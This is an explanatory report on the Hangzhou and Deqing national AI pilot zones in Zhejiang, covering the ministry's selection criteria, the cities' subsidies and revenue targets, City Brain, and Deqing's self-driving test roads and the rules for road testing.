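# Hangzhou and Deqing as national AI pilot zones in Zhejiang

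## How the ministry selected AI pilot zones and what the province did

A National New Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zone (AI pilot zone) is a Chinese city or county whose government has approval from the Ministry of Science and Technology to try out uses of artificial intelligence and policies to go with them. The status applies to the whole city or county, not to an industrial park inside it. In autumn 2019 the ministry gave it to two places in Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai. One was Hangzhou, the provincial capital and home of the internet company Alibaba. The other was Deqing County, in the north of the province near Shanghai and Hangzhou, which was the first county in the scheme.

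The tiers of Chinese local government are, from highest to lowest, the province, the prefecture-level city, the county and the township. Hangzhou is a sub-provincial city, which ranks slightly above a prefecture-level city, and it governs urban districts and counties. Deqing is a county under Huzhou, the city that borders Hangzhou to the north. Deqing therefore reaches the central ministries through both Huzhou and Zhejiang, while Hangzhou is directly under Zhejiang. This difference matters because the ministry wrote its entry conditions with cities in mind.

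### From the national AI plan to the 2019 guidelines

The pilot zone scheme grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) called the plan a seminal document. The science ministry later presented the pilot zones as a way of carrying out the plan locally.

The ministry approved the first pilot zones before it issued guidelines for the scheme. It approved Beijing on 20 February 2019 and Shanghai on 22 May, according to the table in *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The ministry signed the general guidelines on 29 August. It published them on 5 September, with a target of around 20 zones by 2023, as China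 Daily's *AI innovation to get big boost with pilot zones* (2019) reported. It then approved Hangzhou, Hefei, Shenzhen and Tianjin on 17 October, and Deqing on 2 November.

The guidelines are available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*, and they give every zone the same four tasks:

- **Technology demonstrations.** The local government finds practical uses for AI in fifteen fields, from manufacturing, farming and transport to care for elderly and disabled people.
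- **Policy trials.** It tests rules and incentives on matters such as opening and protecting data, intellectual property, recruiting talent, taxation and social security.
- **Social experiments.** It organises long-term studies, across several disciplines, that record how AI affects the behaviour of people and organisations, the structure of employment, and incomes.
- **Infrastructure.** It builds networks, data centres and computing capacity, sets up research bases and open platforms, and releases public data in an orderly way.

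Most local AI policies in China promise some form of demonstrations and infrastructure, but the social experiments are unusual. A zone that took them seriously would have recorded how AI affected local jobs and pay, which is evidence an outsider would want when judging the scheme.

### How an application moved through the system

An applicant first drafted a construction plan setting out its starting conditions, general approach, goals, tasks and safeguards. The provincial government reviewed the plan and sent it to the science ministry, which convened experts to assess it. The experts came mainly from two national committees, one advising on AI strategy and the other on AI governance, along with technical and policy specialists from universities, research institutes and companies. They assessed the plan on paper, before the zone had done anything, although the English translation calls this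 step a "comprehensive proof of concept".

The ministry considered the experts' comments along with its own view of where in the country the zones should go. If satisfied, it publicly announced its approval in a "support letter", a written reply to the government concerned that set out the ministry's expectations for the zone.

After that the local government was to carry out its own construction plan. By the end of each December it had to write a summary of the year's work, which the provincial science department would review before it went to the ministry. The ministry would assess the zone "in due course", with no date set. Finally, each zone would propose policies and practices that had worked, and the ministry would distil them into examples to promote in the rest of the country.

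Under this procedure, a zone is judged mainly against the plan its own government wrote, so the construction plans of Hangzhou and Deqing would be the most useful sources. Neither the versions the ministry received nor the experts' comments have been found. Hangzhou's later action plan is a partial substitute for the plan the city submitted.

Hangzhou received approval six weeks after the guidelines came out, and Deqing a little over eight weeks after. That is a short time to draft a plan and complete a provincial review and an expert assessment. Both governments had probably started work before the guidelines came out, though no document confirms it.

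### Testing Hangzhou and Deqing against the entry conditions

A city had to meet four conditions. It needed universities and research institutes with serious AI work and strong research teams. It needed an industrial base, which in principle meant a national high-tech zone or a national innovation demonstration zone, a core AI industry above 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million at the time) and related industries above 20 billion yuan. It needed data resources, computing centres and good networks. Its government also had to have already published an AI plan or policy, with a special fund and an office or mechanism responsible for promoting the technology.

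On figures published by the city government, Hangzhou comfortably passes the industrial test, whose two thresholds add up to 25 billion yuan. According to *Hangzhou's advantages in elevating AI industry*, an article on the government's English website, in 2019 the city had 212 AI companies large enough to be counted in official statistics. Their combined revenue was 115.77 billion yuan, up 16.96 percent from 2018.

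The city's figure does not separate core AI from related industries, so strictly it does not show whether Hangzhou met either threshold. But Hangzhou would have missed the 5 billion yuan threshold for core AI only if core AI made up less than 4.3 percent of the total. The figure would include less than 20 billion yuan of related business only if core AI made up more than about 83 percent, and a city with over 95 billion yuan of core AI revenue would be very unlikely to lack related industries outside the figure. The ministry also cannot have relied on the full-year figure for 2019, which did not exist in October 2019. The growth rate implies about 99 billion yuan for 2018, still nearly four times the combined thresholds.

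Hangzhou seems to have met the research condition just as clearly. Zhejiang University, which is in the city, began AI research in 1978 and set up a separate laboratory four years later. By the city's count, 7,000 people worked in AI in Hangzhou, 6.5 percent of the national total.

The condition on existing plans and funds is harder to check. The city policy named after the zone, included in a compilation by the industrial policy institute 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), took effect only on 13 January 2020, almost three months after the approval. If the ministry applied the condition strictly, Hangzhou must have met it with earlier plans and funds.

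Deqing could not have qualified under the criteria for cities. The same compilation reprints the county's AI plan for 2017 to 2022, which set targets for core AI output of 3 billion yuan in 2020 and 5 billion in 2022. Even if Deqing met these targets, it would only reach the output threshold for cities three years after its approval. The planners left the columns for 2015 and 2016 blank, with a note that the data were missing or had not been collected. Deqing did have a national high-tech zone, at Moganshan, so it met at least one of the criteria.

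Deqing qualified under a separate clause in the guidelines, which also allowed "certain counties" to apply if they had obvious advantages in the AI industry, robust intelligent infrastructure, outstanding settings for applying AI, strong research and development, and a good record of turning research into products. The clause contains no numbers. Deqing presumably relied on its roads for testing self-driving cars and its mapping industry, which gave it settings for AI that few counties could match. This is an inference from the county's figures and the wording of the clause, since the assessment itself is missing.

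The ministry wrote in the guidelines that it would choose "several counties" to explore how AI could lead a county's economy and support rural revitalisation, the national programme for developing the countryside. But by March 2021 the scheme covered 14 cities and only one county, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *China expands new-generation AI pilot dev zones to Suzhou and Changsha* (2021). Deqing was still the only county among the 17 zones listed in the compilation of January 2022, so its results cannot be compared with those of another county in the scheme.

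### What the support letters asked for

CSET dates Hangzhou's letter to 17 October 2019 and its publication to the following day. Deqing's letter is dated 2 November and was published on 5 November. The table links each entry to a Chinese text on the ministry's website, and English summaries cover the main points.

The table lists Hangzhou's strengths as academic research, an industrial base and "application scene", a common term in Chinese policy for a setting where people can put a technology to use. According to *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019), published on the city's website, the ministry asked Hangzhou to do more basic research, develop key AI technologies, update its institutions so that AI could grow, lead the digital transformation of Zhejiang, and contribute to the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. In return the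 ministry promised support and a periodic review of the city's achievements.

Deqing's strengths were self-driving vehicles, smart agriculture and what the table calls county-level intelligent governance, meaning the use of AI in running a county. According to *China promotes local AI pilot zones*, a report on a 2020 press conference by vice minister Li Meng, the ministry expected the county in return to build on these strengths, improve its AI infrastructure, help establish ethical norms for AI and provide a county-level example of AI governance.

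So the ministry wanted Hangzhou to do research and lead the region, and Deqing to provide a working model that other counties could copy. Neither summary contains a sum of money or a numerical target. This makes success hard to judge, particularly for Deqing, where it is not obvious what would count as having provided an example.

In both letters, the ministry listed strengths that the place already had and told it to build on them. CSET likewise describes the scheme's purpose as encouraging the AI industry to expand in cities where it was already well established. Places chosen this way would probably have grown faster than others even without pilot status. A rise in Hangzhou's AI revenue after 2019 is therefore weak evidence that the status worked, unless someone compares the city with places that were equally strong to begin with.

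### Changes after the approvals

On 29 September 2020, after thirteen months, the ministry annulled its 2019 guidelines and replaced them. CSET's revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* keep the basic definition of a zone as a place for technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments, and the target of roughly 20 zones by 2023. The emphasis shifted to solving major problems in AI science, bringing AI to market, and drawing research, industry and finance together. The ministry also added the aims of exploring a "smart society" and helping to modernise how the country is governed.

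This changed what the ministry wanted from Hangzhou and Deqing, which were already pilot zones. The emphasis on hard technical problems suited Hangzhou, a city with a large university and Alibaba, better than Deqing, a county. The added language on governance was closer to Deqing's assignment.

In August 2022 the ministry announced support for a first batch of ten kinds of AI demonstration project. *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), lists them as smart farms, ports, mines, factories, homes, education, self-driving, medical diagnosis, courts and supply chains. The ministry wanted projects to build mainly on results from national research programmes, to be based mainly in the pilot zones, and to involve the companies that ran national open AI platforms. Zones and provincial science departments were to recommend projects. The ministry would decide which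 to support and would publicise those that met its standard.

Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) passed on the call in *关于转发科技部支持建设新一代人工智能示范应用场景的通知* (2022), a notice of 7 September that gave applicants two weeks to reply. Two of the call's ten themes, self-driving and smart farms, matched strengths that the ministry had recognised in Deqing three years before. This does not prove that a Deqing project won support, and Xinhua's report gives no budget for the projects that did.

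It is unclear whether the scheme is still active in 2026. The deadline for setting up about 20 zones passed in 2023, and Hangzhou's own policy for its zone expired at the end of that year. The city's science bureau (杭州市科学技术局) still included the action plan for the zone in *杭州市科技创新政策选编* (August 2024), a collection of current innovation policies. This shows that the city still had the plan on record. It is weak evidence that the ministry is still running the scheme, because the entry is in a list of important policies issued since 2019, and an old policy can stay on such a list for years.

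### What Zhejiang contributed

The guidelines required Zhejiang's government to review each construction plan before the ministry saw it, and the province's science department to review the annual reports. The province was also to strengthen its "organizational leadership and work guidance" for the zones, a phrase that could cover almost any level of effort. Zhejiang presumably reviewed the plans, since both applications reached the ministry and succeeded. How closely it supervised the zones afterwards is not known.

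The guidelines are vague about funding and give no amounts. The science ministry was to help "through policies and resources", while local governments were to increase their own investment and attract companies. Judging by the guidelines' wording, most of the money would have to come from local sources. CSET writes that both central and local governments give the zones benefits, including financial support, but it provides no figures.

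That seems to be what happened in Hangzhou. The policy named after the zone was a city policy, and the city's science bureau was in charge of it. The subsidies of up to 30 million yuan that Dai described in the South China Morning Post article *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies* were also the city's. In a plan drawn up before Deqing had pilot status, the county government wrote that it would seek priority from the province and from Huzhou in land and energy policy for its major AI projects. The plan does not show what the province granted.

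No provincial sum earmarked for either zone has come to light, and no provincial policy made for either of them by name. Zhejiang did support AI in general, and firms in Hangzhou and Deqing could presumably benefit like firms elsewhere in the province. It already had its own New Generation AI Development Plan when Deqing wrote the county version, which cites it. In 2023 the provincial government's general office, 浙江省人民政府办公厅 (2023), issued guidance on speeding up the AI industry, with these targets for 2027:

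- more than 3,000 AI companies with a total revenue above 1 trillion yuan
- ten industrial clusters on the scale of 100 billion yuan each, combining AI with other industries
- 15 provincial zones for innovative applications of AI
- 100 specialised industrial parks

Further measures, which took effect on 31 May 2025, raised the target to more than 1.2 trillion yuan of revenue by 2030, this time for core AI industries alone, according to Xinhuanet's *With Core AI Revenue Surpassing 300 Billion Yuan* (2025). The same article reports that the province's core AI revenue for 2025 so far was over 300 billion yuan. These figures cover all of Zhejiang, including large AI businesses with no obvious link to the pilot zones, so they don't measure the results of the 2019 approvals.

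### A similar scheme from another ministry

Hangzhou also belongs to a second national programme with a nearly identical name. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) runs national AI innovation application pilot zones, or AI application zones for short. English-language news reports tend to call both kinds "AI pilot zones", but the Chinese terms are easier to tell apart. The science ministry's zone is a *shiyanqu* (试验区), an experimental zone, and the industry ministry's is a *xiandaoqu* (先导区), a leading or pioneer zone.

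The industry ministry's first zone was the Pudong New Area in Shanghai. According to SHINE's *AI pilot zone coming up in Shanghai*, its tasks were to establish a cluster of core AI industry, promote applications and build a system to support innovation. They did not include the social experiments that the science ministry required of its own zones. Shenzhen and a joint zone in Jinan and Qingdao came next. Xinhua Silk Road's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021) reported that the ministry added five more zones in February 2021, including Hangzhou, and asked the city to deepen its use of AI in urban management, smart manufacturing and smart finance. When Zhejiang planned 15 provincial application zones in 2023, it used the industry ministry's term for them.

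From early 2021, Hangzhou held two national AI titles with overlapping aims, and an AI project in the city's administration or factories could fit under either. Before that, it had held the science ministry's title alone for only sixteen months.

Deqing was not among those eight application zones, so the effects of its AI pilot zone are easier to isolate until April 2023. That month, the industry ministry approved a national pilot area there for connected vehicles, which have automated driving functions and exchange data with roads, other vehicles or a control centre. China Daily's *Deqing gets green light to pilot IoV* (2023), a piece of paid content, called it the first national area of its kind at county level. The county's tasks included developing mapping services for self-driving cars with China's Beidou satellite navigation system. This was very close to what Deqing was already doing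 as an AI pilot zone, so it is hard to tell which ministry's scheme led to new test roads or maps there after 2023.

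## Hangzhou: commitments, funding and results

Hangzhou's leaders presented the city's action plan for its AI pilot zone on 28 November 2019, six weeks after the approval. They wanted the city to "take the lead" among Chinese cities in overall AI technology and the AI industry by 2023. The phrase could mean first place or a place near the top, and no published account explains how the city would measure its progress.

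### The action plan and the subsidies behind it

The full text of the plan does not seem to be public. The 2024 compendium by the city's science bureau (杭州市科学技术局) lists the plan as a joint document of the general offices of the city's Party committee and government. The compendium reprints only four of the 35 documents on that list, and the plan is not among them.

The best substitute is *Hangzhou releases guidelines on boosting AI development*, a summary on the city's English website. It lists four of the plan's eight measures: basic research, training, technological research and industrial development. City leaders wanted universities and institutes, including Zhejiang University, Westlake University and Zhejiang Lab, to build world-class research centres and training bases for AI and brain science. They also listed fields for using AI, including health, education, finance, transport, farming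 and the courts. Pan Honghua, deputy director of the science bureau, said AI would be a vital part of the 2022 Asian Games in Hangzhou.

The city also planned to recruit 40 AI specialists, 1,000 high-calibre researchers and 5,000 highly skilled technicians from around the world by 2023, according to *Hangzhou continues efforts to become artificial intelligence hub*. By the city's own count, about 7,000 people worked in AI there at the time, so the 6,040 recruits would have nearly doubled its AI workforce in four years.

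Under the action plan, leading research teams could receive awards of up to 10 million yuan ($1.42 million). In the policy named after the zone, which took effect in January 2020, the city offered such teams up to 5 million yuan, though it could make individual deals with the very best. The larger figure may have included money from other levels of government, but this is unclear from the two documents.

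That January policy does survive in full, in the compilation by 斯百德产业政策研究院, and it shows what the city was willing to pay for:

- 20 percent of a project's research spending, up to 5 million yuan, or up to 20 million for work on chips, core algorithms and operating systems that the city's AI expert committee recommended
- half the price of new equipment for shared research platforms, up to 30 million yuan
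- up to 20 percent of the investment in a demonstration project, with a cap of 3 million yuan for projects of 15 million or less and 10 million for larger ones
- up to 1 million yuan for a company that led the drafting of an international standard

The 30 million yuan in the South China Morning Post's headline was the maximum grant for a shared research platform. An operator had to spend 60 million yuan on equipment to get that much. The typical grant was probably far smaller.

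The city also promised a first-purchase system, in which government bodies buy qualifying new AI products, and said it would open public data to AI companies and regulate new AI businesses with tolerance. The policy set no total budget and left the city and its districts to share the costs under their usual arrangements. It is unclear how much they had paid out by the end of 2023, when the policy expired.

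### Four districts and a modest target

On 13 August 2020 the city chose four of its districts, Yuhang, Xiaoshan, Binjiang and Xihu, as pilot areas for AI. Like the ministry, it picked places that were already strong. *Hangzhou designates four pilot areas for AI development* gives the reasons: Yuhang ranked first in the province for digital transformation, Xiaoshan hosted major AI events, Binjiang had a large AI industry, and Xihu had the leading universities.

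The article puts the value of Binjiang's AI industry at 180 billion yuan in 2020, while the science bureau's figure for the whole city in 2019 was 115.8 billion yuan. One district can hardly have had a much larger AI industry than the entire city had a year earlier, so the two figures almost certainly use different definitions. In *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策* (杭州市滨江区人民政府, 2024), the district government aimed for 190 billion yuan by 2025 from AI and high-end software together, so the 180 billion yuan for 2020 probably included a lot of ordinary software too.

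In December 2020 the city government issued a general policy on science and technology, which the science bureau's compendium reprints. The policy's AI targets for 2025 were an industry of 250 billion yuan and 30 projects demonstrating AI in particular industries.

The first target was not very demanding. It required the industry to grow about 13.7 percent a year, from 115.8 billion yuan in 2019 to 250 billion in 2025. The city had just reported growth of nearly 17 percent for 2019, and at that rate the industry would have reached about 296 billion yuan by 2025. If the city was defining the industry the same way in both figures, it was planning for growth to slow after it became a pilot zone.

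To speed up work on the zone, the city said it would set up an AI sub-fund within its existing guidance fund for start-ups, which uses public money to attract private investors. The sub-fund was meant to steer private capital towards leading AI companies, applications, open platforms and think tanks. The policy does not specify the sub-fund's size. The city had already promised an AI angel fund in January, and the sub-fund may have been that promise restated.

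### City Brain

Hangzhou's best-known public use of AI is City Brain, a system for managing traffic and, later, other city services. The city began developing it with Alibaba in 2016. The system combines data from traffic cameras and other sources to detect jams and accidents and to adjust traffic lights. In the January 2020 policy, the city put City Brain at the centre of its plans for AI demonstrations.

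But City Brain predates the pilot zone. China Daily (2018) reported results from it ten months before the zone was approved. According to government statistics, City Brain made traffic in Hangzhou move 15 percent faster in the first half of 2018, while metro construction had temporarily taken away nearly 20 percent of the road surface.

If that is right, the result is impressive, because losing road space would normally slow traffic. But the figure comes from the government that ran the system, and the newspaper does not say which roads it covers or how officials separated City Brain's effect from other changes. Some drivers may have avoided the building works or switched to public transport. A convincing test would compare junctions with the system to similar ones without it.

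The same article reports that criminal cases fell by 8.9 percent in the first eight months of 2018 and fires by 42.6 percent. These figures are much weaker evidence for City Brain, which was still a traffic system at the time. The city planned to extend it to public security, housing and market regulation in 2019 and to fire prevention later, so it seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop in fires.

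After the approval, Qiu Jianping, chairman of the Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Union, called for Hangzhou to test more AI in daily life, and asked whether the city could put smart delivery vehicles into 100 residential communities. In its December 2020 policy, the city offered driverless car and aircraft projects the public resources they needed, but it is unclear whether anyone tried Qiu's idea on that scale.

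### From research grants to computing vouchers

By 2024 the city was putting much more emphasis on paying for the computing power needed to train and run large AI models. *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施*, issued by the city government's general office (杭州市人民政府办公厅, 2024), raised the annual total of "computing vouchers" to 250 million yuan. Companies renting computing power could use the vouchers to recover up to 30 percent of the contract cost if they used Chinese-made computing facilities or built services on certain officially registered models, and up to 20 percent otherwise. Most companies could claim no more than 8 million yuan a year.

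At a subsidy rate of 30 percent, 250 million yuan supports about 830 million yuan of computing contracts a year. Thirty-one companies claiming the maximum would use up the budget, so the vouchers could substantially help a few dozen model developers but not the whole industry. The city also offered to pay part of the interest on loans for new computing centres, up to 10 million yuan per company a year.

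On 4 June 2025 Hangzhou released a new action plan with 17 measures and 20 supporting policies. Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025) lists the main targets for the end of that year:

- computing power for AI of 50 EFLOPS, up from 25
- annual revenue above 390 billion yuan (about $54 billion) in the core AI industry
- two world-class foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks
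- more than 25 large models for particular industries

One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Hangzhou's 50 EFLOPS target does not specify the precision of those calculations, and AI chips can do many more per second at low precision than at high precision. Comparing the target with figures for other cities or for scientific supercomputers is therefore risky.

The plan also included vouchers worth 1 billion yuan over four years, as *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) confirms. *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025), on the city's English website, gives the figure as 10 billion yuan, which is almost certainly a mistake. One billion yuan over four years is 250 million a year, the same annual amount the city had already promised in 2024.

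The share of costs that a company could recover did increase. In April 2025 the city published a consultation draft of the plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）* (2025), which would let a company combine city and national vouchers to cover up to 45 percent of its costs. By June the maximum was 60 percent. Districts could add their own money. Officials in Shangcheng, in the city centre, proposed in the draft *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施* to match the city's subsidy in full, up to 5 million yuan per company a year.

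The June plan included an AI industry fund of 100 billion yuan. In the April draft, though, that figure is the combined size of the industrial funds investing in AI, including private and bank capital that the city's own funds were to attract. The draft does not specify how much would be public money.

The pilot zone may have had little to do with this. The science bureau was in charge of the January 2020 policy, but the economy and information technology bureau led the 2024 measures, and the April 2025 draft gave the lead to the development and reform commission, the city's economic planning body. Neither the 2024 measures nor the 2025 draft mentions the pilot zone. The draft also assigned AI work to every district and county in Hangzhou, so the four pilot districts of 2020 had lost some of their special position.

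In the draft, officials also wanted to speed up the shift from following to competing in the main lines of frontier AI research, which implies that they thought Hangzhou was still behind the world's leaders in some of them. They planned to develop Chinese-made AI chips, reduce the cost of computing and build computing centres in other parts of the country to train the largest models.

### Robots and revenue in 2026

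Since 2024 the city has focused more on embodied intelligence, or AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. It started from a fairly small base. According to the city's plan for humanoid robots, *杭州市人形机器人产业发展规划（2024—2029 年）*, Hangzhou had more than 200 robot companies in 2023, with an output of 15 billion yuan. One of them, Unitree, had over 60 percent of the world market for four-legged robots.

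*Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the city introduced regulations to support the embodied-intelligence robot industry, covering innovation, infrastructure, industrial growth, applications and safety. A national pilot centre for testing embodied AI in industry opened the same month, about a year after the city said in the April 2025 draft that it would work towards one.

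The same article puts the revenue of Hangzhou's AI industry at 211.6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 23.4 percent from a year earlier. That implies about 171 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. On this measure, the city almost certainly passed its old 2025 target of 250 billion yuan. To reach the newer target of 390 billion, it would have needed about 219 billion in the second half of 2025, over a quarter more than in the first, which is possible but far from assured.

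These figures and targets depend on what counts as AI. The science bureau's 2019 figure covered 212 companies above a certain size, the 2020 target was for the "AI industry", and the 2025 target was for the "core AI industry", which should be narrower. Hangzhou has very large companies, such as Alibaba and the camera maker Hikvision, and counting more or less of their business as AI could change the total considerably. The company counts are also hard to compare. The article that repeats the figure of 212 for 2019 also gives Hangzhou 523 "large-scale companies", and Xinhua reported more than 500 AI companies by 2024.

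Xinhua also described Hangzhou as the home of Unitree and the AI model developer DeepSeek. There is no known evidence that the pilot zone's subsidies or policies contributed to either company's success.

| Target | Set in | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lead among Chinese cities in AI | 2019 | 2023 | No published measure |
| Recruit 6,040 AI specialists, researchers and technicians | about 2020 | 2023 | No report found |
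| AI industry of 250 billion yuan | 2020 | 2025 | Very probably passed, but **definition unclear or changed** |
| 30 AI demonstration projects | 2020 | 2025 | No report found |
| 50 EFLOPS of computing power | 2025 | 2025 | No report found |
| Core AI revenue above 390 billion yuan | 2025 | 2025 | About 171 billion in the first half, **definition unclear or changed**; full year unknown |
| AI investment funds of 100 billion yuan | 2025 | 2025 | No report found |
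| More than 700 large core AI companies | 2025 | 2025 | No report found; **definition unclear or changed** |
| National pilot centre for embodied AI | 2025 (draft) | none | Opened in May 2026 |

### The missing social experiments

Hangzhou has results in three of the four tasks the ministry gave every zone. City Brain is a substantial demonstration, although it predates the zone. The city has also built up computing power and tried policies such as the vouchers and the robot regulations. Work on public data continued as well. In the April 2025 draft, officials planned to let approved operators use public data in five more fields.

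Hangzhou's January 2020 policy has only one sentence on social experiments, which promises to support experiments on uses of AI and to explore new methods of government. This fell well short of the long-term studies the ministry had asked for. The city named no subject to study, no department to do the work and no date for results.

Hefei, which the ministry approved on the same day, was more specific. In its plan, also in the compilation, the city chose manufacturing, education and elderly care as settings for its experiments and made five departments responsible. It wanted the findings to inform ethical standards and policy on AI.

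Hangzhou did not repeat its promise in the December 2020 policy, the 2024 measures or the April 2025 draft. It is unclear whether the city ever ran a social experiment, and there are no known published results. A university team could have run one without mentioning the pilot zone, so the omission from the city's policies does not prove that none took place.

In January 2020 the city also promised to set up a system of AI statistics and publish regular reports on its AI development and smart-city governance. A series of figures from 2019 onwards, using one stated definition of the AI industry, would show how much of the growth in the table is real.

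## Deqing: self-driving tests, mapping and county government

Deqing has about 550,000 people. Its main assets in 2019 were its mapping companies and its roads for self-driving tests. The science ministry expected the county to build on its work in self-driving, smart farming and county government.

Deqing's mapping industry has its own business district, Geographical Information Town. The county hosted the first United Nations World Geospatial Information Congress in November 2018 and is now home to the UN Global Geospatial Knowledge and Innovation Centre. 周国辉 (2025), a former vice-chairman of Zhejiang's political advisory body and a strong supporter of Deqing, writes in *继承发扬“德清模式” 打造县域经济样板* that the centre's arrival gave the county the chance to develop the mapping industry.

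President Xi Jinping announced China's plan for the centre in September 2020, more than ten months after Deqing became an AI pilot zone. Hosting the centre therefore can't have been a reason for the approval, though the 2018 congress could have been.

周国辉 also describes how a Deqing brick and tile factory set up a joint research and production body in the 1980s with a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The ministry asked counties for a good record of turning research into products, and officials may well have used this history in their application.

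### The roads came before the status

On 15 June 2019 the county government promised to finish a closed test track for self-driving cars of 172 mu (11.5 hectares) in September, open at least 900 km of public roads to tests by the end of the year, and open all its roads in 2020. It also promised 5G coverage in the towns and then the villages, and a fund of at least 5 billion yuan for the industry. The business news service Yicai Global reported these promises two days later.

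The news report gives no year, but it almost certainly dates from 2019. It mentions the UN congress of "November", which took place in 2018, and converts the fund's value at about 6.93 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate in June 2019.

Deqing opened 949.3 km of test roads on 25 October 2019, according to *Delta region to build world-class information communication hub* (2019), an article on Zhejiang's English website. MarkLines' *Deqing County of Zhejiang issues province's first road transport operation licenses* gives the same day and month for the opening of the closed track and the issuing of the licences, so it must describe the same event. The track opened about a month late and the roads two months early.

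The ministry approved Deqing eight days later. The track, the roads and the first licences therefore didn't result from the pilot status, although the county may have hurried to have them ready for its application. The June promises also came before the ministry published its guidelines.

In 2019 Deqing's test network was more than seven times as long as Beijing's (123 km) or Shenzhen's (124 km). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a government can open an existing road to tests just by giving permission, and a quiet country road is an easier place to test than central Beijing.

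Other places have since opened many more roads. By October 2026 China had 57,000 km of open test and demonstration roads, an industry ministry official said at a conference reported in China Central Television's *工信部：智能网联汽车迈入规模化应用新阶段* (2026). Deqing's 949.3 km would be about 1.7 percent of that, still a lot for one county. The ministries' counts differ, though, and a transport ministry official at the same conference put the length of self-driving test roads in use at over 30,000 km.

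### How a car gets from the track to the road

Developers use closed tracks to find faults where they can do little harm. People's Daily Online's *这座试验场，让“聪明的车”开上“智慧的路”* (2026) describes an emergency braking test at a track in Shenzhen, in which the driver keeps pressing the accelerator as the car heads for a dummy obstacle and the car has to brake by itself. Engineers there can also vary the street lighting, drive through artificial rain and fog, and change the lane markings to those of other countries. The site covers 645 mu, nearly four times the area of Deqing's original track.

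On public roads, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave in ways a test engineer wouldn't plan. The most dangerous situations are rare. Cao Xudong, who runs the self-driving company Momenta, said in China Central Television's *技术、法规、安全同步发力 我国自动驾驶发展跑出产业化加速度* (2026) that some situations occur only once in 100,000 or even a million kilometres. In simulation, engineers can repeat such a situation thousands of times with small changes. In September 2022, Anji, another county under Huzhou, unveiled a large database of driving scenarios with Alibaba's cloud business and the start-up Haomo.AI, China Daily reported.

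The car also has to identify which lane it is in. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by a few metres, about the width of a lane. Engineers reduce the error to centimetres by combining signals from BeiDou satellites with corrections from ground stations and readings from motion sensors on the vehicle.

A precise position is of little use without an equally precise map. A high-precision map contains the lanes, kerbs and stop lines, so the car's computer can calculate, for example, that the car is half a metre from the edge of a turning lane. It can also plan for a bend that the cameras can't see yet. But the map goes out of date whenever a road crew moves a lane.

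Roadside sensors supply information that satellites and maps cannot, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Traffic lights can help too. Tongxiang, a county-level city that later joined a pilot with Deqing, sends the state and countdown of the lights at more than 500 junctions directly to its self-driving buses, according to 艾婧一 and 费美琳 (2026), in *乌镇峰会黑科技！桐乡自动驾驶“宝宝巴士”升级亮相*. The buses no longer depend on reading the lights with a camera, which glare, fog or a large vehicle can block. This only works where the equipment is installed and maintained, so the length of equipped road matters as well as the length of open road.

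### Permits and surveying rules

The national rules for road tests date from 2021, and Huzhou issued its own in 2024. *南浔区智能网联车辆道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）* (2025), the rules of Huzhou's Nanxun district, is legally based partly on both. Deqing is also under Huzhou, so the city's rules presumably apply there too.

Tongxiang's draft rules, *桐乡市智能网联汽车道路测试和示范应用管理实施方案（试行）*, are a good guide to the steps a company goes through, although the details in Deqing may differ. The city drew them up for its joint pilot with Hangzhou and Deqing, and they have four main stages:

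| Stage | What the company may do | What it must have done first |
|---|---|---|
| Road test | Test on designated public roads | Simulation, closed-track tests and an inspection by an outside laboratory |
| Demonstration | Carry people or goods on a trial basis | 240 hours or 1,000 km of self-driving on the proposed roads |
| Commercial pilot | Charge for the service | 360 hours or 1,500 km of demonstrations there, plus 100,000 km of tests and 50,000 km of demonstrations overall |
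| Empty driver's seat | Test with a safety operator at a remote control desk | 30,000 km of self-driving on open roads, or 1,000 km per vehicle by remote control on a closed track |

A company applying for a road test submits a safety declaration, which a panel of experts reviews. If the city confirms it, the police issue temporary number plates. Each vehicle needs at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Safety drivers need three years' driving experience and no record of drink-driving. When the driver's seat is empty, a second safety operator must still be in the vehicle or following it, and be able to take over.

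Within 24 hours of an accident, the company must give the police data, including video, covering at least the 90 seconds before it. This should make it much easier to establish whether the software or the safety driver was at fault.

However, the distances in the table are short for judging safety. A company whose vehicles caused an accident every 10,000 km on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 km without one. The requirements can help identify a bad system, but meeting them doesn't show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

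Under Tongxiang's draft, the police could penalise the safety driver for a traffic offence, or the vehicle's owner or manager if there is no safety driver. A draft revision of the national road traffic law, published in August 2026, would instead make the manufacturer or importer responsible for offences committed while the self-driving system was on.

Collecting map data is regulated separately. Under an August 2022 notice from the Ministry of Natural Resources, a company that collects, stores, transmits or processes coordinates, images or laser scans of roads from connected vehicles is surveying, even during a road test. A Chinese company must have a surveying licence to do this or hire a firm that has one, while a company with foreign investment must hire a licensed firm.

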